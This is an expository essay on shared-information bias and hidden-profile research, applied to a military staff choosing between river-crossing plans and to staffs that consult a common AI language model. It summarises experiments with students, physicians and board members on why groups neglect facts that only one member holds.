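# Shared-information bias and hidden profiles when a military staff consults one AI source

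## What a hidden profile is, and how a military staff now uses AI

Shared-information bias is the tendency of groups to mention, repeat and rely on facts that every member knew before the discussion, and to neglect facts that only one member knew. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by giving small groups a decision they can get right only by sharing what each member separately knows. Military staffs often face such decisions when officers from different specialisms meet to compare plans and recommend one to a commander. Some of these officers now also consult a large language model, a program that answers questions and drafts text from the documents people give it.

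### Three officers and a river

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, set out the arithmetic of the problem with three people, two options and eleven abstract facts. Put three staff officers in place of their X, Y and Z: one for intelligence, one for logistics, and one for fires, meaning artillery and air strikes. They have to compare two ways of getting a brigade across a river. Course of action A uses a ford in the north and course of action B uses a bridge in the south. (A course of action is one of the candidate plans that a staff compares for its commander.)

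Four facts favour B, and all three officers know them. The bridge can carry tanks, the brigade has rehearsed a crossing there, the far bank offers cover, and a neighbouring brigade is close enough to help. Seven facts favour A, but the officers share only one of them, that the northern route is shorter. The intelligence officer alone knows that the enemy has moved a tank company away from the ford and seldom flies drones there. The logistics officer alone knows that there is a fuel depot near the ford and that another unit's trucks will clog the bridge road for two days. The fires officer alone knows that the guns can cover the ford from their current positions and that the radar that locates enemy artillery reaches that stretch of the river.

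| | Facts for A that all three know | Facts for A that one officer alone knows | Facts for B that all three know | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Logistics officer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Fires officer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Staff as a whole | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 for A, 4 for B |

Shared information is the facts that every member of the group holds before discussion. Here, those are the shorter route and the four points in favour of the bridge. Unique information is the facts that only one member holds at that stage, here the other six. Stasser and Titus call these "unshared", as do many later papers. In a real headquarters, many facts are known to several people but not everyone, such as four out of ten. Stasser and Titus acknowledged such cases but left them out to keep the model simple.

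An officer's prediscussion preference is the option the officer favours before the group talks. If every fact weighs the same, as the example assumes, each of the three officers arrives preferring B by four facts to three. If the commander asked for a show of hands at this point, all three would vote for B, but their unanimity should not be very reassuring because the votes rest largely on the same four facts.

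This is a hidden profile, a decision in which the shared facts favour a worse option and the best option shows only when the members pool their unique facts. The 1985 paper calls it a "severely biased" distribution of information, and the bias lies only in who knows what. If all three officers knew all eleven facts, each would count seven for A and four against, and they would choose A without needing to discuss it. If they all knew four of the facts for A and each held one more alone, each would see five for A and four against, and talking would only make them surer. The total evidence is the same in every case, but the staff has to talk to get the answer right only in the hidden profile.

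The staff can move to A without pooling all its facts. An officer who has three facts for A and four for B is undecided after hearing one new fact for A, and leans towards A after hearing two. So if each officer volunteers one unique fact, everybody hears two new ones and counts five to four, and the staff moves to A with half of its unique information still unspoken. If only the intelligence officer speaks up and gives both of her facts, the other two change sides, but she still prefers B because she has heard nothing new. Repeating the case for the bridge changes nobody's count, though it can easily fill the hour. The student groups in the 1985 experiment mostly stayed with the option they had favoured at the start, which is striking given how little sharing a change of mind seems to need on paper.

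The example simplifies real decisions in two ways. It treats all facts as equally important, but one solid report of mines in the ford would outweigh the fuel depot, the radar and the rest together. It also uses "best" in the narrow sense of Stasser and Titus, who mean the option that most of the group's combined information supports and say plainly that it need not be the correct one. If the ford floods in April and nobody on the staff knows it, A is still the best option in their sense. Their model also concerns judgments for which no accepted logic yields a demonstrably right answer. Choosing between two river crossings is a judgment of that kind, because an officer who sees the merits of A cannot prove them to the others as one can prove a sum.

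### What a staff does, and why its members know different things

A military staff does the work a commander needs in order to make decisions. It is divided into specialist sections, such as intelligence, operations, fires, logistics, communications and protection, and it grows quickly with the size of the unit. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat operations, some division staffs have more than 580 authorised posts. The cell that plans the division's later battles has nine, including planners for maneuver, intelligence, fires and sustainment (supply, maintenance and medical care), but it has to borrow a protection planner.

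The Army's planning method has seven steps. The staff receives a mission and analyses it to work out what the higher headquarters wants done and what means are available. It develops courses of action, plays each one through against the enemy's likely reactions, and compares them. The commander approves one, usually after hearing the staff's recommendation, and the staff turns it into an order. Headquarters that combine several services use a joint process with much the same seven steps.

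Each section feeds this process from its running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, August 2024) lists the usual contents: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activities and capabilities, civilian considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. The standard template also has a place for comparing courses of action. Every section applies the same criteria, ranks the options, and recommends the one most supportable from its own field's point of view.

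A staff is therefore divided into sections so that each can gather information the others lack. In its handbook on the planning method, the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the Army's experience from exercises and operations, expects staff members to look for information relevant to their own functional areas and use it in their recommendations. Villanueva and colleagues give examples of what a section should track, mostly scarce items that few others in the headquarters would think about, such as bridging equipment, decontamination gear for chemical attacks and radars that find enemy guns. Each section also receives the latest reports on its own subject from lower and neighbouring units. The information everyone shares comes from fewer sources, chiefly the order from above, the commander's guidance, the common map display and the daily update briefing.

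Stasser and Titus observed that people assemble specialists because they believe each one knows something the others do not, and that this helps most when the total evidence favours one conclusion and each member's portion favours another. This is a hidden profile, so a staff would be most useful when it faces one. It is harder to say how often that happens. Specialisation guarantees unique facts, but those facts need not favour a different conclusion from the shared ones. In many planning problems they presumably favour the same one, so a discussion that neglects them does no harm.

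Some staff habits affect whether the unique facts come out. Villanueva and colleagues complain that sections give their commanders too much raw data, and they want staffs to brief conclusions instead. If the facts are two, four and three, they write, the commander needs the nine, and the officers should keep the working ready in case somebody asks for it. This is sensible advice when a commander has little time, but in the river example an officer whose overall count is four to three for the bridge would brief "B" and mention the two facts that nobody else has only if asked. The rule about judging from one's own field has the opposite effect. A logistics officer who followed it strictly would leave tanks, cover and rehearsals to others, look at fuel and traffic, and recommend the ford. But officers who already have a favourite may not be able to keep their own field apart from the general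 picture like that.

The example also puts all three officers in the same room, which is often not what happens. The U.S. Army paper reports findings from observers who coach division staffs through exercises. They often see planners who are supposed to support the planning cells spend their time with their own sections. A few people in the plans cell develop the courses of action, sometimes without enough scrutiny from the rest of the staff, and then pass the plan on by dropping files in a folder. In such a headquarters, some of the unique information is never discussed at all.

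### Where language models enter the work

Military staffs now have ready access to AI, at least for unclassified work. On 1 September, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. By late September the platform had drawn more than two million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). These figures are weak evidence of AI use in war planning, because operational plans are often secret and the new ChatGPT service covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). But Canter (2026) wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that if a revolution in automating office work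 is under way, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon".

Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described a cautious use of AI in planning in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They fed the division's order to a tool that extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines, and used another to write a first draft of the mission analysis. Their plans officer talked through the scheme at the map for twenty minutes, and half an hour later a model had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. Models also drafted timelines, warning orders and pointed questions for the executive officer to ask at the staff's synchronization meeting. The officers built the courses of action by hand, with the plans officer, commander and operations officer standing together at the map. They regard this boundary between the models' work and their own as their most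 important finding.

Others divide the work between staff and AI differently. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that had the job of building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war-game team that asked a model for its initial plan. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the Army's Command and General Staff College that lacked an intelligence officer and had the model Claude judge which of five courses of action the enemy was most likely pursuing. The paper also sketches a prototype in which copies of that same model play the chief of staff and every section under him.

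*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for going further. The four officers who wrote it looked for places where AI could help in the joint planning process and found one at nearly every step. They say models could fuse intelligence and readiness reports during mission analysis, generate several courses of action faster and from a wider range of perspectives than a planning team can, play the enemy in the war game, and weigh the options against the commander's priorities. To compare courses of action, they favour having people and the model judge separately and someone then combine the judgments, which in effect makes the model a voting member of the group. They warn planners against overreliance, meaning the acceptance of AI advice when it is wrong. But they also list "reducing reliance on individual expertise" as a benefit,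 and in the river example six of the seven facts in favour of the ford come from individual expertise.

These uses give the staff different kinds of information. An accurate list of the tasks in a division order contains what the officers could have read for themselves. A proposed course of action answers the question they are meeting to settle, and all of them may read it before any of them has spoken. Orders, maps and the commander's guidance have always given a staff common ground, but usually without indicating which option is best. What changes when everyone at the table has read the same AI answer?

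## What the hidden-profile experiments found

The answer depends partly on how groups without AI treat information that all their members already have. Many of the experiments on this derive from a mock election for student president.

### A mock election

Stasser and Titus invented three candidates and wrote 16 facts about each, on matters such as hobbies, grades, dormitory visiting hours and local drinking rules. A separate sample of people had already rated such facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best candidate by the raters' average judgment. The voters were 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four.

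In 18 groups, every member read all the facts about the candidates. In the other 39, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. In 21 of those groups, the researchers distributed the facts so that everybody would lean towards B. All four members read all four of A's bad points and all four of B's good ones, but each read only two of A's eight good points and one of B's four bad ones, which nobody else in the group had. In the remaining 18 groups, half the members leaned towards B and half towards C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to produce a fuller exchange.

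This is a harder hidden profile than the river crossing. If a student subtracted bad points from good ones, B started five points ahead of A, and the student would have to hear six of the nine useful facts that the other three held before A came out ahead, compared with two for each officer at the river.

The students studied their sheets, privately noted their favourite candidate, handed the sheets back and wrote down all they could remember. Each group then went to a separate room and chose a candidate. Afterwards, the students again privately noted their favourite and repeated the memory test. The instructions had warned them that other group members might have read different information.

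| How the researchers dealt out the facts | Members favouring A before discussion | Members favouring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts to everyone | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Divided, everyone leaning to B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided, half leaning to B and half to C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Fifteen of the 18 fully informed groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, seven of 38 groups did, or 18% (one more group never agreed on anybody). Every group had the same 48 facts among its members, and the researchers assigned students to conditions at random, so the gap comes from who knew what. Discussion also increased support for the wrong choice. In the groups that leaned to B, 61% of members favoured him before the discussion and 75% after it. Groups split between B and C chose A slightly less often than the other groups with divided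 facts, though with so few groups the difference means little.

Members' initial preferences predicted most of the results. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 47 began with one candidate ahead, and he won in 43 of them. The seven divided groups that chose correctly had all happened to begin with at least two members who favoured A. Even in those groups, discussion probably did not uncover the hidden profile. More likely, the members who already favoured A persuaded the others.

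The memory tests support the same conclusion. After the discussion, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, even though most of them had already read those points on their own sheets. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, although their colleagues could have told them new ones. This evidence is indirect, because Stasser and Titus inferred what people had discussed from what they could recall.

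### How lopsided the discussions are

The main result of the 56-group experiment has held up in later research. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled the results of 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of groups working on such a task, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater proportion of the talk on shared facts, but did not necessarily bring out more unique ones. A planning cell of nine may therefore bring out no more unique facts than a smaller one.

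Researchers agree less about how strongly discussion favours shared facts. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Twenty-three of the studies compared how much groups discussed shared and unshared facts. The correlation was .69 in favour of shared facts, where zero would mean equal discussion of both. It was .86 on judgment tasks with no provable answer, though that figure comes from only four studies, and .62 on tasks with a right answer.

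Another team pooled 45 effects from 20 publications and also found that groups discuss shared facts more than unique ones, though by a smaller margin than the team had expected. The margin was smaller when groups had few options to choose from and when they talked for less than half an hour. It also tended to be smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where the options were equally attractive. This is odd, because groups do so badly on hidden profiles. If discussion is somewhat less biased there and the decisions are still wrong, then biased discussion can't be the whole explanation, and some members must hear a new fact without changing their minds.

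The two meta-analyses have mixed implications for a staff. Choosing a course of action is a judgment task, the type with worse results in Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's figures. In the other meta-analysis, results were better for groups that compared few options and for those that finished within half an hour. A staff usually compares only a few courses of action but rarely finishes that quickly.

Groups also seem to do better when their members think the problem has a provable answer. Stasser and Stewart tested this in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) by giving groups of students a murder mystery to read and discuss. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the guilty suspect, and others believed they would have to make a judgment without it. When the critical clues were unique, 67% of the groups that expected a solution named the right suspect,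 against 35% of those that expected to judge. The groups that expected a solution also spent more of the discussion on the critical clues. The wording of the task may have made such a difference because a murder mystery has clues that clear one suspect or convict another, and their importance is obvious once somebody mentions them. Some parts of a staff's problem are like this, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank, but the choice between the bridge and the ford is mostly a matter of judgment.

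Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that, across 25 studies, sharing unique information correlated at .50 with team performance. General openness, meaning how freely members talked about the work whatever each of them knew at the start, correlated at .32. These correlations don't establish that sharing improves performance, since good teams may share more because they are good. Teams also shared more when their members resembled one another, which is a concern for anyone assembling specialists. In the four studies that looked at it, teams shared much more when many members could have found the right answer alone, even though these teams had less to gain from pooling what they knew.

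### Doctors and board members

Most of the subjects in these experiments were students with no training in the decision and no reason to care about it, so the results may not apply to a military staff. Doctors are a better comparison for staff officers, since they have professional knowledge and are used to diagnosing problems together. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose. All three physicians knew some of the details, and the rest were divided among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared details, and they brought them up earlier.

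Leaders of the medical teams repeated more of the case information than other members did, and they repeated unique information at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. The student experiments could not show this. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, reported that leaders also asked more questions and connected the talk to the diagnosis. Teams that brought out more unique details were more accurate overall, but bringing out more shared details made no difference, which makes sense because every member already had them. A military staff also has someone who runs its meetings, usually the chief of staff or the executive officer, so the findings about leaders may be the most transferable part of the medical studies.

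Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, came closer to hospital conditions and to a military staff's mix of ranks. Their 24 teams each had a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student, who separately watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient. In half of the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on information that appeared in only one version. The teams mentioned shared details more often than unique ones and gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in these hidden-profile cases than in the others. But the teams were formed for the study, and people who work together every day may have learned what to ask one another.

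Managers do no better than students. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) put 141 managing and supervisory board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, all paid professionals, in groups of three to choose a manager. Each of the three candidates had ten characteristics. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, but every member saw three of each. The other two each had four good and six bad, and every member saw all four good ones but only two bad. Eight other board members who saw the complete profiles in advance all picked the best candidate.

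Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision (19%) chose the best candidate. Coffeng and colleagues cite a review that puts the usual success rate on hidden profiles between zero and 30%. When two or three members initially favoured the same candidate, the group chose that candidate in 29 of 35 cases. None of the 18 groups in which nobody initially favoured the best candidate chose him. With one initial supporter, two of 16 groups chose him, and with two supporters, five of seven did. The numbers are small, but the results look very similar to those from 1985.

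On a seven-point scale, members also averaged about 5 for confidence that they had chosen the best candidate and 5.5 for satisfaction with how they had chosen. Confidence had essentially no relation to whether the group was right, but it was higher in groups that had started with a majority and in groups that had finished quickly. A commander who asks a staff how sure it is may therefore learn mainly how much its members agreed before the discussion.

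This experiment is hard to reconcile with the murder mystery, because the instructor told the board members that one candidate was objectively the best and that their task was to find out which. Telling a group that a right answer exists apparently isn't enough when members still have to weigh one good quality against another. Nobody told the board members that their information differed, which may also have mattered. Staff officers know, at least in principle, that their information differs.

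### Money and memory

The most serious criticism of the classic design is that it relied on memory. The students in the 1985 experiment returned their sheets before the discussion, whereas a staff officer would not plan a river crossing from memory after one reading. The students also had no stake in the result and had to judge for themselves how much a candidate's views on visiting hours mattered. A quarter of those whose sheets leaned towards B favoured A anyway.

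In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes re-ran the election at Ohio State University with cash payments. They labelled each characteristic as positive, neutral or negative, and each student earned a dollar for every positive characteristic of the elected candidate and lost fifty cents for every negative one. The money made preferences more uniform, and 90% of the students whose sheets favoured the wrong candidate preferred him before the discussion. It did not improve the decisions. When the students gave back their sheets after three minutes, only two of 18 groups found the best candidate, which is worse than guessing. The same students then did two more rounds in which they kept their sheets, and all 12 groups found him.

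The students had remembered only about a third of what they read. Lightle and colleagues calculated that members would have to remember 58% for a group to have even odds of succeeding, assuming that they shared everything they remembered. So they ran a second experiment with seven characteristics for each candidate instead of 16, and each student saw four of the seven. The students remembered 85% correctly, enough for groups to succeed 78% of the time by the same calculation, but the groups succeeded only 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

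The researchers traced most of this shortfall to mistakes. The students misremembered about an eighth of the facts, for instance recalling a positive one as neutral. If one member gets a shared fact wrong, the other three can correct it, but nobody can correct a mistake about a unique fact. The groups used the information they had quite sensibly, and 93% of them chose a candidate with the highest score on the checklist they had filled in together. But the checklists contained mistakes, more often about the facts that favoured the best candidate.

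This is partly good news for a staff, because officers bring written estimates to the table and can look things up. A logistics officer who is wrong about a fuel depot can check. But the 12 out of 12 result probably overstates how much written notes help. The students had a label on each fact, a payoff formula and a checklist, so with their information sheets in hand they only had to read out the facts and add up the values. Lightle and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which groups that kept their information found the hidden profile every time. A staff has notes but no formula, so it has to judge how much weight to give, for example, a fuel depot compared with a rehearsal.

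Real officers also bring convictions, whereas the students had held their opinions for a few minutes. Manata, Boster and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Effects of Partisan Bias at the Group Level of Analysis*, gave a hidden profile with a political element to groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats. The groups tended to decide in line with their party, and this changed how often they got the answer right. A shared loyalty can apparently influence a group as shared facts do, even though it doesn't appear on any information sheet. The artificial experiments may therefore understate the problem for a staff that has been attached to one plan for weeks.

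### How often a real decision is a hidden profile

Another doubt is whether information is often distributed this way outside experiments. Suppose chance decided which five of the eleven facts in the river example all three officers knew, and each officer alone received two of the other six. There are 462 ways to pick the five. Only seven of them, or 1.5%, contain all four facts for the bridge and one for the ford. In each of the other 455, at least two officers would arrive preferring the ford, and a quick vote would correctly choose it.

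Facts are not distributed at random in a headquarters, though. The order and the briefings may be a day or two old, while a new report usually reaches one section first. If the enemy has moved since division wrote the order, most of the facts against the plan will be unique to one section, and most will point the same way. Hidden profiles should then be much more common than 1.5%, and most common just after the situation has changed. This is a guess based on how headquarters work, and no one seems to have measured it.

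Pooling information may also help outside hidden profiles. In Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's analysis, information sharing correlated with better performance at about .36 on tasks without a hidden profile, compared with .53 on hidden-profile tasks with a provable answer. But this is a much weaker reason to worry about shared-information bias than the 1985 result, because neglecting unique facts that agree with the shared ones seldom changes the decision.

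When researchers kept the total information constant and changed only who held it, students made different decisions, and teams of doctors and medical trainees made more wrong diagnoses. This is strong evidence that the distribution of information caused the difference, but it doesn't show how often a practised staff would fail. The subjects were mostly strangers who met once, talked for about a quarter of an hour and could not check anything. A staff works on a plan for days, and its members know roughly who is responsible for what. It also has ranks, deadlines and a plan that people have already put work into, any of which might make it harder to raise an awkward fact late in planning.

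Observing real staffs would not easily settle the matter either. As Coffeng and colleagues point out, it is very hard to measure decision quality objectively outside the laboratory. An experimenter can judge a group's choice because they have seen the information given to every member, but nobody in a headquarters has seen everything the staff knows.

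## Why groups repeat shared facts and discount unique ones

A unique fact can change a group's decision only if the member who holds it remembers and mentions it, and the others give it enough weight to drop the option they came in with. Psychologists have found failures at each step but disagree about which matters most. The answer affects how much a chief of staff can expect to gain from getting every section to speak up.

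### How likely anyone is to mention a fact

Stasser and Titus's explanation doesn't require anyone to be biased. Suppose that each member of a group remembers and raises any given fact with probability p, whatever the others do. A unique fact comes up with probability p, because only one person can raise it. A shared fact goes unmentioned only if all n members fail to raise it, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a group of five with p = 0.3, the chance that nobody raises a shared fact is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so on average the group hears about 83% of its shared facts and 30% of its unique ones.

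Adding members widens the gap. In a planning cell of nine, the chance that someone mentions a shared fact rises to 96%, while the chance for a unique fact stays at 30% because it still depends on one person. Better preparation narrows the gap. If p is 0.9, which may be realistic for officers with their running estimates open, a group of five mentions practically all of its shared facts and 90% of its unique ones.

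The same arithmetic can reverse a decision. In the river example, the three officers share all four facts for the bridge but only one of the seven for the ford. If p is 0.3, each shared fact has a 66% chance of coming up. On average, the staff then hears 2.6 facts for the bridge and 2.5 for the ford, although it holds four for the bridge and seven for the ford. It hears more facts for the ford, on average, only if p is above about 0.38.

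Lightle and colleagues got their 58% threshold by doing this calculation for their paid election. The chance that a group of four recalls a shared fact is s = 1 − (1 − p)^4. The best candidate had eight good points, all unique and worth a dollar each, and four bad points, all shared and costing fifty cents each. His rival had four shared good points and four unique bad ones. The best candidate looks better when 8p − 2s > 4s − 2p, or 10p > 6s, which holds only when p is above 0.58.

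The formula treats a discussion as one round of remembering, but real discussions last longer. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, describe how Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys added time to the model in 1994. As a group talks, it runs out of unmentioned shared facts, so the next new fact is increasingly likely to be unique. The table shows the effect for the group of five, if each member has a 30% chance in every round of raising any fact not yet mentioned.

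| Round | Shared facts the group hears for the first time | Unique facts the group hears for the first time | Unique facts heard in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 14% | 21% | 51% |
| Third | 2% | 15% | 66% |

The medical teams described earlier roughly followed this pattern, mentioning shared details sooner and unique ones later. But a group benefits from the unique details only if it keeps talking long enough to hear them. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that members lose interest in new facts once they have agreed on an option, so agreement tends to come just when the unique facts would have started to appear. A deadline can have the same effect. A staff that votes after the first round in the table has heard less than a third of what its members separately know.

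The formula also counts a fact once, no matter how often people repeat it. Brodbeck and colleagues report that groups repeat shared facts proportionally more often than unique ones, even after both have come up. The formula also assumes that people say whatever they remember, though they may have reasons to keep quiet. In *Do you want to convince me or to be understood?* (2012), Faulmüller, Mojzisch and colleagues gave pairs of people a task that called for open exchange and no incentive to argue a case. The participants still passed on more facts that supported their own preference than facts that did not.

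Brodbeck and colleagues suggest several reasons why people tend to mention facts that support their own preference. People may hold back facts that would make them look inconsistent, or they may think the supporting facts are better. They may also be following the ordinary conversational rule that someone who states an opinion should explain it. If the commander asks the fires officer for a view, the officer says that the bridge looks best and explains why. The officer can honestly leave out the guns that could cover the ford, because they are not a reason to choose the bridge.

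### How members weigh a fact once they hear it

People can choose badly even after hearing every fact, so a group's failure to share information is only part of the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with individuals instead of groups. Each participant read part of the information about a personnel decision, named a favourite, and then read the record of an invented discussion in which three people had brought out every fact. Participants did not have to speak up, and no one could rush them into agreeing. Even so, most of those whose initial information had favoured the wrong candidate failed to pick the best one.

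The participants also rated the facts, and they gave higher ratings to those that supported their first choice than to those that counted against it. This difference statistically accounted for their tendency to stick with that choice. Psychologists use the term preference-consistent evaluation for judging a fact to be more credible or important because it supports the option one already favours.

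People may do this without being stubborn. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, suggest that people accept a fact without much checking if it fits their beliefs, but look for a mistake if it clashes with them. Anyone who looks hard at a fact is likely to find a weakness. An officer who favours the bridge hears about the fuel depot near the ford and asks how full it is and when anyone last checked. These are good questions, but the officer has probably not asked anything similar about the rehearsal at the bridge.

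The 2003 experiment did not rule out another explanation, social validation, in which people treat a fact as more credible or important because others confirm it. Whenever a speaker in the invented record mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too. Nobody else can confirm a unique fact this way, although Brodbeck and colleagues make an exception for information that carries its own evidence, such as a chart in a boardroom. A drone photograph would presumably do the same in a headquarters. Brodbeck and colleagues also report an ownership bias, meaning that people trust facts they brought with them more than facts they hear from others. This also favours shared facts, because every member brought those.

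Several people confirming a fact is a reason to trust it more only if they learned it separately. If three officers read about the neighbouring brigade's position in the same division order, their agreement shows that they read the order correctly, not that the order was right. One officer's report from that morning may be more reliable.

Faulmüller and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in an experiment in which 90 students chose one of three candidates for a professorship. Candidate A was the best. Every student read a record in which two invented colleagues confirmed facts that mostly favoured candidate B. Some students had first received a sheet that favoured candidate C. If the colleagues' confirmations swayed people, these students should have moved to B, but only 19% did, while 58% stayed with C and 23% chose A.

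Other students had started with a sheet that favoured B, so the confirmed facts supported their own preference. The same share of them, 58%, kept their first choice. Confirmation therefore made no measurable difference to whether students kept their first choice, though each condition had only about 25 students. Faulmüller and colleagues acknowledge that they had not swapped the facts between candidates, so candidate C may have had some appeal of his own. They corrected this in their second experiment, which measured how much harm an early preference does.

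| What the participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one complete list of facts, then decided | 87% of 15 people |
| Read three partial lists together, then decided | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one partial list, named a favourite, read the other two lists, then decided | 25% of 16 people |
| Each read one partial list and named a favourite, then met in threes to decide | 7% of 15 groups |

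Participants in the second and third rows read the same three lists with no time limit. Success fell from 78% to 25% when participants named a favourite after the first list. Ownership bias may explain some of the drop, because the experimenters labelled the first list as the participant's own only in the third row.

Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how often a group of three would succeed if everybody knew everything and each member had a 25% chance of seeing the right answer. If the majority decides, at least two members must be right, which happens 16% of the time. If one member who sees the answer can always persuade the others, the group succeeds 58% of the time (1 − 0.75^3). Even an ideal discussion would therefore fail about four times in ten because of preferences members formed beforehand. These figures are rough, since the 25% comes from 16 people, four of whom were right.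 Two more correct answers would have raised the 58% to 76%.

The majority rule is probably closer to what happens when a group has to make a judgment. When only one of the board members studied by Coffeng and colleagues initially supported the best candidate, that member seldom persuaded the group to choose that candidate. But those supporters knew only their own share of the facts, and someone who had seen all the facts might have argued more convincingly.

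Early preferences also allow a fact to influence a group without anybody mentioning it. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge what grades they had earned, first alone and then together. They found that a fact had more influence on the group's judgment when more members had known it beforehand, which is the common-knowledge effect. Suppose that anyone who knows a student has good attendance judges the grade to be six points higher. The average of the members' initial judgments then rises by six points if all three know about the attendance, but by only two if one does. Unless the discussion changes somebody's mind, the fact counts three times as much in the first group as in the second.

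In Gigone and Hastie's experiment, the discussions seldom did. Gigone and Hastie later concluded that members "exchanged and combined their opinions but paid little attention to anything else". According to Brodbeck and colleagues, the groups made 36 judgments in 56 minutes on average, which left about 90 seconds per student and little time for more. A staff spends much longer on a course of action, but in a synchronization meeting it may handle dozens of smaller matters at about that speed.

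In the experiment described in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, members who had more knowledge in common with the rest of the group were more influential. An officer who spends the day on fuel returns shares less knowledge with the rest of the staff than an operations officer who attends every briefing, and so may have less say, even when the decision depends on the fuel returns.

### What happens when members know each other's favourites

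According to Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, the psychologist Andreas Mojzisch says that 90% of group discussions begin with members stating their preferences. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ran four experiments on the effects of knowing these preferences. The first three involved no real discussion. Each participant read some information about job candidates, and some also received a note, invented by the researchers, about which candidates the other members favoured. Everyone then read all the information that the others supposedly held. Participants who had seen the note were less likely to pick the best candidate.

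In the fourth experiment, 180 students met face to face in 60 groups of three. The groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt traced the effect to attention. A memory test showed that participants who knew the others' favourites paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later* reports that in one version of the task, about hiring an airline pilot, people who had exchanged preferences remembered little of the information that followed. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that participants were defending a position and that the note about the others' preferences gave them more to take in. The harm also occurred when the note showed that one of the others favoured the right candidate. This is a separate problem from discounting a fact after examining it, because people who have stopped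 listening never examine the fact.

*Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) reports a later experiment on whether it matters what the others prefer. In groups of four, 120 students compared two applicants for a job in a travel agency. Each student read a sheet that described the applicants as about equally good, then chose one. Some students were then falsely told that two of the other three agreed with them and one did not, some were falsely told that all three disagreed, and some were told nothing. The students then read three more sheets, supposedly from the others, in which the new facts ran three to one against whichever applicant they had chosen. Every student's first choice was therefore wrong, and the sheets contained enough information to discover this.

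| What students learned about the others | Chose the better applicant in the end |
|---|---|
| Two of the three agreed with them | 22% |
| All three disagreed with them | 56% |
| Nothing | 53% |

Finding themselves in the majority made the students less than half as likely to correct a mistake, partly because they gave less weight to new facts that went against their view. Rothmund and colleagues attribute this to a common rule of thumb that an option many others prefer is probably the right one. In the river example, the three officers would learn from a show of hands that they all agreed, and each would then be less likely to take the fuel depot or the radar seriously. An AI recommendation that the whole staff has read beforehand might have a similar effect.

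Learning that the others agreed with them hurt students' choices much more than learning of disagreement helped. Students who learned that they were outnumbered did no better than those who learned nothing of the others' preferences, even though the other three supposedly favoured the right applicant and the students could have succeeded by following them.

Rothmund and colleagues also told half of the students that one applicant was provably better, and the rest that it was a matter of taste. Students who believed there was a provable answer weighed the new facts more fairly, but only if they had learned nothing about the others' preferences, and their final choices were no better in any condition. This may partly explain why the Dutch board members did so badly even though they knew that one candidate was objectively the best. They talked face to face, so they probably found out early on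 who favoured whom.

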